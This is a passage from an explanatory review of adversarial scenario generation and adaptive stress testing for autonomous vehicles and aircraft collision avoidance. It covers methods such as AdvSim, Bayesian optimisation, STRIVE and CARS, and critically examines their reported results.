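These rates probably exaggerate the danger considerably, although the comparison between recorded and altered scenes is still informative. Each system plans once, and the evaluation then moves the ego vehicle along that plan for five seconds while everyone else follows a fixed path. A working car replans many times in five seconds, so it would see the other vehicle begin to swerve and could brake. The systems in this test saw only the first second of the altered movement. The other drivers don't react either. In one example, P3 changed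 lane to avoid a reversing bus, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Even in the recorded scenes, which the human drivers got through, 8.5% to 20.4% of the plans ended in a collision. Closed-loop simulation would be needed to find out which of the colliding plans the systems would have corrected in time.

### Failures that a planner-only test would miss

Earlier searches mostly gave the planner a perfect list of the road users around it. A search set up this way cannot find a collision caused by failing to see someone. In one of AdvSim's examples, the search changes the movement of a bus, and the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian crossing nearby. In another, PLT plans a path through a crossroads that hits a vehicle and two pedestrians hidden from its sensors. The search had not altered the pedestrians' movements, and a planner with a perfect list would have known about both of them.

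The intermediate outputs also got worse. On a standard detection score out of 100, NMP fell from 81.7 to 72.7 and PLT from 83.5 to 75.2. The error in their predictions of other vehicles' positions five seconds ahead grew by about 0.4 metres. Perception and prediction worsened by similar amounts in both systems, but NMP's collision rate rose by 27.7 percentage points and PLT's by 19.5. Wang and colleagues attribute PLT's smaller increase to its planner, which combines learned and hand-designed safety costs.

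However, they did not run the same search with perfect perception, so the paper doesn't show how many of the collisions depended on the sensors. P3's results suggest that many did not. Its collision rate almost quadrupled, but its detection score, measured differently from the other two, fell only from 64.9 to 63.2. The altered traffic may have been harder to drive through, or P3 may have missed the one vehicle that mattered, which would barely change an average over all the vehicles in view.

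### Fewer tests than the alternatives

Wang and colleagues also compared five search methods on P3. Their "random search" is a simple form of hill climbing. It changes one parameter, keeps the change if the score rises, and otherwise makes the opposite change.

| Method | Tests per scene | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, which mutates the best paths so far | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| NES, which estimates the direction of steepest increase from random samples | 400 | 19.1% |
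| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD, which also uses earlier estimates of that direction | 100 | 14.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |

Bayesian optimisation found the most collisions with the fewest tests. A search took 0.06 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 1.33 hours for the genetic algorithm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of parameters and to abrupt changes in the score, which make its slope hard to estimate. The advantage is large, but it was measured on one driving system with one set of tuning choices. The 28.5% also differs, without explanation, from the 32.0% that the paper reports for P3 elsewhere. The comparison lacks a baseline that draws 75 feasible paths at random and keeps the worst, so it doesn't show how much the surrogate model contributed.

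Scenarios found for one system were often much easier for another. Those found for PLT caused collisions in 31.6% of PLT's plans but only 13.1% of P3's. Those found for the weak IL system caused collisions in 6.8% of P3's plans, fewer than the unaltered recordings did. Scenarios found for P3, the strongest system on the recorded scenes, transferred better, with collision rates between 22.2% and 26.4% for the other three. A developer who searches for failures in one release can't assume that the same scenarios will be hard for a substantially different one. The developer has to search again, and then can't compare the releases directly as Waymo's fixed test set allows.

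### Why more parameters weaken the search

Each test improves the surrogate model's predictions only in a limited region around it. If that region covers a fifth of the range of each parameter, five well-placed tests cover one parameter and 25 cover two. Ten parameters need 5¹⁰ tests, or almost 10 million. A vehicle whose acceleration and steering change every half second for five seconds has 20 parameters. With 75 tests, almost all of this space is far from any test, so the predictions there are hardly better than the initial guess.

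According to *AutoODD* (2025), a paper on automated audits of opaque models, the Gaussian process often marks many directions as "equally promising" in high dimensions, and the search can get stuck near where it started. One remedy is to describe the scenario with fewer numbers. *AutoODD* mentions searches restricted to low-dimensional subspaces, and one that works on the instructions given to a learned traffic simulator. In the second approach, the search might choose only where another driver is heading, and the simulator fills in the rest of the movement. But if the simulator never generates a particular manoeuvre, the search cannot find the failures that manoeuvre would cause.

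AdvSim's results illustrate the problem. The collision rate for P3 was 32.0% when the search altered one vehicle and 33.5% with two, but fell to 26.9% with five. Searching with five vehicles should find scenarios at least as dangerous as searching with one, because the search could in principle leave the other four almost unchanged. P3 also predicted the traffic less well as the number of altered vehicles grew, so the fall in collisions probably reflects a weaker search rather than a safer system. Wang and colleagues suggest that physically plausible combinations of the sampled paths were harder to find with several vehicles.

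### When the search finds no failure

Even with a single parameter, the smoothness assumption can cause the search to miss a failure. Suppose the cutting-in car leaves 2.4 metres of clearance at both 12 and 13 metres per second. With the length scale from the earlier example, the surrogate model also predicts about 2.4 metres at 12.5, with a standard deviation of only 3 centimetres, so no sensible acquisition rule would test there. But driving software can change its behaviour abruptly, for example when the planner switches from braking to swerving or a detector loses an object for a few frames. If such a change causes a collision only between 12.4 and 12.6 metres per second, the search will miss it, and the model's uncertainty there will remain small.

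Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, developed a version of Bayesian optimisation that can either find a counterexample or prove that a controller meets its safety requirements. The proof depends on assumptions about how smoothly the measures of safety vary. For a simple controller, an engineer may be able to justify these assumptions from the mechanics, but this is much harder for a neural network that processes lidar data, because moving an object slightly can make a detection vanish.

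An unsuccessful search does not put a limit on the crash rate either. If a tester draws 75 scenarios at random from the base distribution and none ends in a collision, the 3/n bound puts the collision rate below 4% per scenario with 95% confidence. Seventy-five scenarios chosen by Bayesian optimisation give no such bound, because each choice depends on the earlier results and the scenarios no longer represent ordinary traffic. However, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* found that random tests can miss failures entirely, sometimes even when the tester uses as much computing power as it took to train the system.

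AdvSim's search also keeps the weather and sensor condition fixed, so it can't find failures that require wet asphalt or a dirty lidar. If a search finds no failures, but the same method with the same settings readily finds them in similar systems or in a version with a planted fault, that suggests failures of that kind are rarer or harder to reach in the system being tested.

### Methods since AdvSim

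Bayesian optimisation is still used for problems with few parameters. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* uses much the same loop to test a motion planner with a detailed simulator of vehicle dynamics. *D4+* (2025) searches for sequences of hostile manoeuvres in CARLA with both Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of manoeuvres from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards those that came closest to causing a failure, and repeats. It does not need a surrogate model, but it usually takes more simulations than Bayesian optimisation.

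When the tester can see inside the system, gradients are often more efficient than Bayesian optimisation. They show how each small change to the scene would affect the score, so the search doesn't have to infer this from separate tests. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) used Bayesian optimisation to design physical patterns that mislead a driving network. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) compared this approach with a gradient method on 40 stretches of road in CARLA, and the gradient method found more effective patterns with far fewer simulated drives. The first author of the McGill study also turned to gradients. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) placed misleading objects in a learned three-dimensional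 copy of a scene. Many of these objects also misled the driving network in the original scene, including in real environments, if the copy was close enough.

These results concern objects and patterns that mislead cameras, so they do not show that gradient-based search would work better than Bayesian optimisation for altering traffic around a lidar-based system. Gradient-based search also requires a renderer and a driving network through which the tester can compute gradients, which an outside examiner would rarely have.

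The McGill and AdvSim searches both choose a scenario's parameters before it starts. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, published in 2026, instead trains an adversary that chooses its actions step by step as the traffic develops. The adversary can respond when the ego vehicle brakes or changes lane, unlike a vehicle on one of AdvSim's fixed paths. The paper compares this approach with existing search methods on the variety and quality of the failures and on how quickly each method finds them. The results suggest that reinforcement learning can be an effective testing tool.

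## Searching for the likeliest collision at a crosswalk

An adversary with full control of a simulated pedestrian can almost always cause a collision, for example by making the pedestrian run into the side of a passing car. Developers learn more from collisions that fairly ordinary behaviour could cause. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely failure, according to a model of how road users and sensors behave. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes this task from falsification, which looks for any failure, and from estimating the probability of failure. AdvSim is closer to falsification, because it filters out impossible paths but doesn't prefer likely ones.

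The method comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the older TCAS. The team searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

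Many of these cases required pilots to do something they rarely do, such as suddenly climb or descend towards another aircraft. But in some encounters between three aircraft, ACAS X gave all three the same instruction, and following it did nothing to separate them vertically. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design problems.

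### How the adversary controls the simulation

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. They set up the search as a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action and receives a reward at each step, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action.

Here the agent is the adversary. At each step it chooses six numbers for each pedestrian: two for acceleration (along and across the road) and four for the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The simulator then advances one step and returns how unusual the choice was and whether a collision occurred. Because the adversary controls every random element, the same choices from the same starting point always produce the same run, so a tester can replay any collision exactly.

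The measure of how unusual an action is, its Mahalanobis distance M, is its distance from expected behaviour in units of standard deviation. For independent quantities aᵢ with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, it is:

M = √( Σ (aᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² )

The expected pedestrian walks straight ahead at a constant speed, and the expected measurement error is zero. The variance of the pedestrian's acceleration is 0.1 in the direction of walking and 0.01 sideways, so the standard deviations are about 0.32 and 0.1 metres per second squared. A sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared therefore has M = 10, while the same acceleration straight ahead has M = 3.2.

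The adversary receives one of three rewards at each step:

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × D if time runs out, where D is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian
- −log(1 + M) otherwise

If a run ends with the pedestrian 3 metres from the car, the adversary loses 13,000 points. A hundred steps at M = 10 would lose it only 240, so in practice any collision scores better than any near miss. The distance term helps early in the search, before the adversary has caused a collision, because ending 2 metres away instead of 3 scores 1,000 points more. Once the adversary can cause collisions, it can improve its score only by making its actions less unusual.

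### Tree search against a neural network

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find actions that earn a high total reward. Koren and colleagues compared two such algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the choices it has tried, and returns most often to branches that scored well or that it has rarely explored. It picks seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of setting the accelerations directly. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions based on the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car.

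The system under test was a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead. It drove at 25 mph and treated the nearest pedestrian on the road as the vehicle ahead, so it would stop at the crosswalk. It ignored anyone off the road. Koren and colleagues knew that ignoring these people was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it.

The tests used three starting arrangements, with every pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second. In the first, one pedestrian started 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane, roughly at the kerb, and in the second, one pedestrian started 4 metres from the centre. The third had two pedestrians, one 2 metres away on the near side and the other 5 metres away on the far side. The cost in this table is the sum of log(1 + M) over the run, so a lower cost means a more likely collision by this measure.

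| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: cost | Tree search: cost without sensor noise | Network: simulator steps | Network: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian at 2 m | 491 million | 131 | 71 | 800,000 | 62 |
| One pedestrian at 4 m | 1.85 million | 38 | 15 | 800,000 | 1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 161 | 104 | 1 million | 52 |

The paper says that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. This is true of the first and third rows, but in the second the figure is 43%. The tree-search counts are averages over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single run averaged about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps in the three rows. By that count, the network still needed fewer steps in the first and third rows, but tree search needed far fewer in the second.

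The second case is the most useful for a developer. The pedestrian keeps walking, with almost no unusual movement, and the car hits them. At 1.4 metres per second, someone starting 4 metres from the lane centre needs about 1.5 seconds to reach the road. The car covers almost 17 metres in that time without reacting, although it could stop in about 9 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car look beyond the kerb.

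In the first case the pedestrian turns towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for this collision and the one with two pedestrians, and say neither helps a designer improve the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* likewise found that the method tends to produce unavoidable failures.

### What the reward counts as likely

One problem with −log(1 + M) is that it can rate a sudden swerve as likelier than a gentle drift. Suppose one pedestrian swerves, accelerating sideways at 1 metre per second squared for a single step, then behaves exactly as expected for nine steps. Another drifts, accelerating sideways at 0.1 metres per second squared for all ten steps. Both end up with the same sideways speed. The swerve has M = 10 once, for a penalty of log(11) = 2.4. The drift has M = 1 ten times, for a larger total penalty of 10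 × log(2) = 6.9.

The Gaussian model behind M gives the opposite result. The probability density of each step is proportional to exp(−M²/2), which gives e⁻⁵⁰ for the swerve and e⁻⁵ for the drift. The drift is therefore e⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, times likelier.

| Cost per step | One step at M = 10 | Ten steps at M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 + M) | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| M | 10 | 10 |
| M²/2, from the Gaussian model | 50 | 5 |

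The logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so it penalises many small deviations heavily but a single very large one only lightly. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) changed the penalty to M, which gives the two pedestrians equal penalties. The aircraft study had used the logarithm of the actual probability density, which ranks them correctly.

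Even with the correct formula, the most likely single run can be a strange one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. Similarly, the adversary scores best when the sensors have no errors at all, though real sensors always have some. With six numbers per step, an ordinary random draw has an M of about 2.3, and 50 such steps add a penalty of about 60 under the logarithmic reward. Sensor noise added the same penalty to the tree-search result in the first case, which accounts for most of the network's advantage there. The network was better at maximising the score, but a run with ordinary sensor noise is no less realistic.

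The ranking also depends on the pedestrian model. Koren and colleagues chose its variances so that pedestrians would cross the street with some sideways movement. If the sideways variance were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the Gaussian penalty for the swerve would fall from 50 to 5. Their model gives pedestrians the same expected behaviour whether or not a car is coming, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

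Another weakness is that the model draws each step's errors independently. A badly calibrated sensor can misplace a pedestrian by the same amount for the whole approach. This could be a single fault, but the model gives it a very low probability because it counts the error at each step as a separate coincidence. The "most likely" collision is therefore the most likely only under these assumptions, which nobody had fitted to observations of real pedestrians.

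### Covering a range of starting positions

The original network had to be retrained for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced it with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and gave it the starting conditions as an input. The new network didn't need access to the simulator's internal state. In training, the car started 26 to 44 metres from the crosswalk at 8 to 14 metres per second, and the pedestrian's position and speed also varied.

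To compare the new network with the older methods, the researchers divided the range of each of the five starting quantities in half, giving 2⁵ = 32 regions. Starting from the centre of each region, tree search found a collision in 21 regions, the original type of network in 29, and the new network in 25. The new network found a collision in all 32 when it could try several starting points in each region and keep the best, but the older methods had only one starting point per region. Even when the new network used the same 32 points, its most likely collision was more likely than any the older methods found.

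### Searching for failures in only one of two versions

Lee and colleagues developed differential stress testing to find cases where a new software release fails but the old one doesn't. It runs two copies of the simulator in parallel, one for each release, and feeds both the same random seeds. The adversary's reward goes up by a bonus R if the new system fails and down by R if the old one does. If the new system doesn't fail, its miss distance is subtracted from the reward, and if the old system doesn't fail, its miss distance is added. Unlikely events in either run also reduce the reward.

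This example uses an invented collision bonus of 100 points and leaves out the penalty for unlikely events. If the new release hits a pedestrian and the old one passes with 2 metres to spare, the adversary scores 100 + 2 = 102. If both hit the pedestrian, the adversary scores 100 − 100 = 0. If neither does, but the new release passes at 1 metre and the old one at 3 metres, the adversary scores −1 + 3 = 2. The search therefore moves towards situations in which the new release does worse than the old one, even before it finds a collision.

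Lee and colleagues used this to compare ACAS X with TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best-scoring runs from each. Among these 27,000 runs, they found 28 in which ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and TCAS did not. When they swapped the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. They note that this agrees with studies using plain random simulation, which also show that ACAS X is safer. But the counts don't measure relative risk, since the adversary chose the events and the 28 runs came from only 10 encounters.

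The individual failures are more informative. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In some of the cases where only ACAS X failed, TCAS had prevented the collision by alerting earlier. A driving release that brakes later to avoid false alarms could involve the same tradeoff. The developer could use a differential search to find where the delay matters, but not to determine whether the release is safer overall.

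### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

Reinforcement learning needs many simulator steps, and each step is slow in a detailed simulator with realistic sensors. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) run most of the search in a simple, low-fidelity simulator and then adapt the results to a detailed, high-fidelity one. They use the backward algorithm, which other researchers had introduced to teach a network to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration.

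The search first finds a collision in the faster simulator. The slower simulator then replays the adversary's actions, which may no longer cause a collision because the two simulators differ. Training starts ten steps before the end of this replay, so the network at first needs to learn only the last few actions. Each time the network finds a collision, the starting point moves four steps earlier, until the network can cause a collision from the beginning. The network can depart from the original actions, so it may find a similar collision even if the original one doesn't happen in the slower simulator.

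Some collisions in the faster simulator are spurious, meaning they result from its inaccuracies. If the network can't find a collision within a set amount of training, the starting point moves back anyway. After five consecutive failures, the algorithm discards the example. This saves computing time because the early attempts are only a few steps long, but it doesn't prove that no similar collision exists in the slower simulator.

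Koren and colleagues tested the method on a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with the same kind of driver model as before. In each test, they made the low-fidelity simulator less accurate in one respect. The table gives the number of steps each method took in the high-fidelity simulator to find a collision. The last column gives the results when the network started with what it had learned in the low-fidelity simulator.

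| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Direct search | Backward algorithm | Backward algorithm with earlier learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

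The lidar test is the most impressive because the adversary in the high-fidelity simulator could also alter the distance readings, which had no equivalent in the low-fidelity one. Reusing the earlier learning was less reliable than it appears from the table. Koren and colleagues saw several other cases where it found no collision but training from scratch did.

The savings count only steps in the high-fidelity simulator. The low-fidelity simulator needed another 25,600 to 112,000 steps. With these included, training from scratch took more steps than direct search in the first three tests. In such cases, the method saves time only if the low-fidelity simulator takes less time per step. The paper gives just one count per method and doesn't show how much the counts vary between runs.

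The final test used DriveSim, a detailed simulator from the chip company Nvidia. After 265,450 steps in a faster simulator, the algorithm found a collision in DriveSim in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, or about 9 seconds per step. A direct search of 44,800 steps would have taken about 110 hours. The car was still driven by the simple follow-the-leader formula, so the result shows that the method can work with an industrial simulator but doesn't show that it can find failures in industrial driving software.

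Starting from collisions found in a simpler simulator also biases the search. If that simulator has no cameras, it can't produce a collision in which low sun hides a pedestrian, and the search may miss that collision in a detailed simulator that does model glare. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want to find some likely and instructive failures. They warn that the same bias could make them seriously underestimate the total probability of failure, which the method is not designed to measure.

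### Use and teaching since 2025

Adaptive stress testing now also appears in research on testing other kinds of vehicles. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a way to find the most likely failures of maritime systems whose internal workings the tester can't see. For cars, *MARL-OT* (2025), which uses several reinforcement-learning agents to look for safety violations, cites the backward-algorithm paper.

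Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, who co-wrote all the stress-testing studies of aircraft and crosswalks above, also wrote a textbook on this research with Sydney Katz and other colleagues. *Algorithms for Validation* covers searching for failures, estimating their probability, and using formal methods to prove that certain failures are impossible. A bookseller's listing, Schweitzer's *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), gives a planned publication date of about 10 November 2026. A free version was already available when a talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, used the book to teach stress testing, again with the example of two aircraft trying to avoid a collision. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* covers the same subjects and also draws examples from self-driving cars. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* lists Katz as the course's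 instructor.

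## Keeping adversarial scenarios plausible and avoidable

If a simulated car swerves into the ego vehicle from a metre away, no driving software can prevent the crash, so the developer learns little from it. A useful adversarial scenario has to be plausible, meaning that real road users might behave that way, and avoidable, meaning that a good driver in the ego vehicle's place would not have crashed. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a driver looking at a phone may well hit a car waiting at a red light, but the waiting car has no way to avoid the collision.

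Adaptive stress testing favours likely behaviour, so it addresses plausibility but not avoidability. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. They counted a failure whenever a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25 failures the search returned, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

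### Paying the adversary for variety and fault

Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One gives the adversary a bonus for finding failures that differ from those it has already found. The algorithm divides each path into the same number of segments and measures the difference between two paths as the average distance between the centres of matching segments. The bonus is proportional to the new failure's average difference from the earlier ones. With the same number of search iterations, the results were clearly better, but pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures. In four others the first car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in the remaining six the second car came too close to the first.

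The other change counts a collision only if the car was at fault. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the Mobileye paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. RSS defines a minimum safe distance between two road users. If the car reacts instantly, as Corso and colleagues assumed, the safe distance to a pedestrian who is not moving along the road is:

d = v² / 2b

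Here v is the car's speed and b is the braking that the rules require, 0.7 g. A car at 11 metres per second therefore needs almost 9 metres. The situation is dangerous once the pedestrian is too close both along and across the road, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the distance along the road, the car must brake at 0.7 g or more. If it was the sideways distance, the car only has to stop any sideways movement towards the pedestrian. Under RSS, a time step is improper if the car doesn't respond as required. A collision counts only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold.

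Corso and colleagues trained an adversary with each reward in a scenario with one pedestrian and sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most of the collisions. In one, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the RSS reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most, the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise caused the car to drive into a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it.

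However, RSS assigns fault based on how the car responded after the situation became dangerous, so a collision may not count as the car's fault even if the car could have avoided it by stopping earlier for a pedestrian who was obviously about to cross. Corso and colleagues also tested the two rewards separately, so their results don't show whether combining them would find failures that are both varied and the car's fault.

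### Searching within a learned model of traffic

The crosswalk studies defined likely behaviour with a few hand-picked variances. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022) instead used recorded traffic to learn which behaviour is likely. Their method, STRIVE, uses nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore.

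STRIVE's traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, and can generate new examples from them. It receives a map and two seconds of each vehicle's motion, and generates the next six seconds. Each vehicle's future depends on its own latent vector. The network decodes all the vectors together, one time step at a time, so that the vehicles respond to each other. It also gives a probability distribution over each vector, in which common behaviour is more probable than rare behaviour.

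STRIVE generates a scenario by starting from a recorded scene and adjusting the latent vectors of all the non-ego vehicles. It searches for vectors that reduce the distance between the ego vehicle and whichever vehicle is best placed to hit it, while penalising unlikely vectors, large departures from the recorded scene, and collisions among the non-ego vehicles.

STRIVE reduces the penalty for unlikely behaviour most for the vehicle nearest the ego vehicle. In a simplified example with a single moment in time, one car is 2 metres from the ego vehicle and another is 5 metres away. STRIVE weights them in proportion to e⁻² and e⁻⁵, so the nearer car gets about 95% of the weight for causing the collision. Its penalty shrinks to 5% of the full amount, while the other car keeps 95% of its penalty. Rempe and colleagues reduced the penalty because their training data contained no collisions, and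 a large penalty made it difficult to produce any. As a result, the traffic model places the weakest constraint on the vehicle whose plausibility matters most, although a simple mechanical model still limits how it can move.

This search uses gradients, which normally requires access to the internals of the system under test. STRIVE avoids this requirement by keeping an imitation of the planner within the traffic model. At each step it runs the real planner, adjusts the imitation to match the resulting path, and computes gradients through the imitation. For the main planner in the study, the imitation's path ended up 1.23 metres from the real one. The search took six to seven minutes for a scenario with ten vehicles.

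### Looking for an escape path

A collision in a plausible scene may still be unavoidable, for example if two cars squeeze the ego vehicle from both sides. STRIVE therefore runs another optimisation, which adjusts the ego vehicle's latent vector to avoid a collision and the other vehicles' vectors to keep them on their new paths. STRIVE keeps the scenario in the test set only if this optimisation finds a likely path without a collision.

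Rempe and colleagues tested a rule-based planner with perfect perception. The planner followed lanes, chose the path that covered the most distance at a low estimated risk of collision, and replanned five times a second. They also ran tests in which a replay of the recorded human drive took the planner's place. They started with 1,200 recorded sequences and kept the ones that seemed likely to produce a useful collision, fewer than 500.

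| Planner | Collisions in recorded scenes | Collisions in altered scenes | Collisions with an escape path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1.2% | 27.4% | 86.8% |
| Replay of the human drive | 0% | 43.7% | 82.4% |

About 24% of the searches against the rule-based planner produced an avoidable collision. Rempe and colleagues also compared STRIVE with a method modelled on AdvSim, which changes one vehicle's acceleration and steering without a learned traffic model. In the replay scenes where both methods caused a collision, STRIVE's attacking vehicle accelerated about half as hard and left the drivable area less often (10.8% versus 16.5%). An escape path existed in 83.5% of STRIVE's scenarios and 73.4% of the other method's.

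They then sorted the collisions into ten clusters by the direction and heading of the other vehicle at impact, and labelled each cluster by looking at examples. Head-on collisions were the most common. Many of these, and many collisions from behind, happened with every planner setting they tried, because the planner could not change lanes. This is the most useful finding for a developer, since tuning the planner would not have fixed the problem.

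Tuning helped with some of the others. This table gives results on scenes that the researchers had held back from tuning:

| Planner settings | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, generated scenes | Impact speed, generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Tuned on both kinds | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |

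With a single group of settings, the planner crashed less in the generated scenes but more in ordinary driving. Rempe and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training a small network to detect danger from the last two seconds of traffic and switch to a second group of settings. The result is encouraging, but the planner was simple and still crashed in more than half of the generated scenes.

The escape path is also a lenient test of avoidability. The optimisation uses every other vehicle's motion over the next six seconds, so the path can start slowing down before there is any sign of danger, which a real driver can't do. However, a failed optimisation does not prove that no escape path existed.

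### What a careful and competent driver would have avoided

Another approach is to check whether a particular model of a human driver would have crashed. Waymo uses such models to grade its software, but they can also be used to sort scenarios. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard from the "careful and competent" driver in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. Its method, CARS, attributes a collision to the system under test if this driver would have avoided it.

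CARS makes the most threatening surrounding vehicle the adversary, scoring each vehicle at every step on 13 measures, such as distance and closing speed. Another vehicle takes over only if it has the highest score for five steps in a row. A diffusion model controls the adversary, generating its movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Xiao and colleagues first trained the model on recorded traffic, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle.

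After a collision, CARS reruns the encounter with both vehicles on their original paths, but lets a reference driver brake the ego vehicle. In the main driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), the driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. Xiao and colleagues also checked the results against RSS and a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver. They trained the adversary on nuScenes and used it without retraining on AD4CHE (Chinese highway traffic) and RounD (a German roundabout).

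| Dataset | Avoided by FSM driver | Avoided by Japanese model | Avoided under RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| AD4CHE | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| RounD | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

CARS produced 408 collisions on nuScenes. All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of them, and only 2.2% were unavoidable for all three. Avoidance rates were lower at the roundabout, probably because these drivers can brake but not steer.

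The reinforcement-learning reward does not depend on whether the reference driver would have avoided the crash, although the paper presents avoidability as a goal of generating scenarios. The high rates may instead come from rewarding a sustained approach, which gives a driver more time to brake than a sudden swerve does. Of the collisions the FSM driver prevented, 35.6% required only comfortable braking, which suggests that the system under test, a research planner, was fairly weak.

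Xiao and colleagues describe 88.7% as a lower bound on the share of avoidable collisions, because steering might have prevented some of the others. But their published formula subtracts the reference driver's braking from the speed at which the ego vehicle originally drove. If the ego vehicle was already braking at 4 metres per second squared and the reference driver adds 6, the total is 10, well above the reference driver's limit. This could make some unavoidable collisions look avoidable. The adversary also can't adjust its path when the reference driver slows down, so a car that had been steering towards the ego vehicle may now pass harmlessly in front.

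### One encounter, several verdicts

When Xiao and colleagues applied the FSM test to collisions generated by STRIVE, the driver avoided only 7.3% of them. This result isn't directly comparable with STRIVE's own figure of 86.8%, because the two tests measure different things.

Suppose a van pulls out and blocks the lane 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. STRIVE's optimisation has the van's path in advance, so it can slow the car before the van pulls out, and the collision counts as avoidable. The FSM driver travels 7.5 metres before reacting and needs about 18 metres in total to stop, even with full braking, so the collision is unavoidable by the FSM standard.

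Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a simpler test. They call a collision avoidable if, at any point in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. They compute the stopping distance as v²/13 + 1.5 metres, with no allowance for reaction time. This gives 9.2 metres in our example, so the same collision is avoidable again. They describe the thresholds as their own rule of thumb and the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

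The verdict also depends on the ego vehicle's speed before the danger appeared, because CARS starts the reference driver at that speed. At 8 metres per second, the FSM driver would need only about 13 metres to stop and would not reach the van. But if the software drives too fast past a row of parked vans, the reference driver may be unable to stop either, and the test will classify the collision as unavoidable even though a slower approach would have prevented it. The reference driver would have to choose its own speed on the approach for the test to detect this. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) comes closer by resetting the simulator and letting an expert driving policy control the ego vehicle, although the result then depends on how good the expert is.

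### Scenarios written by language models

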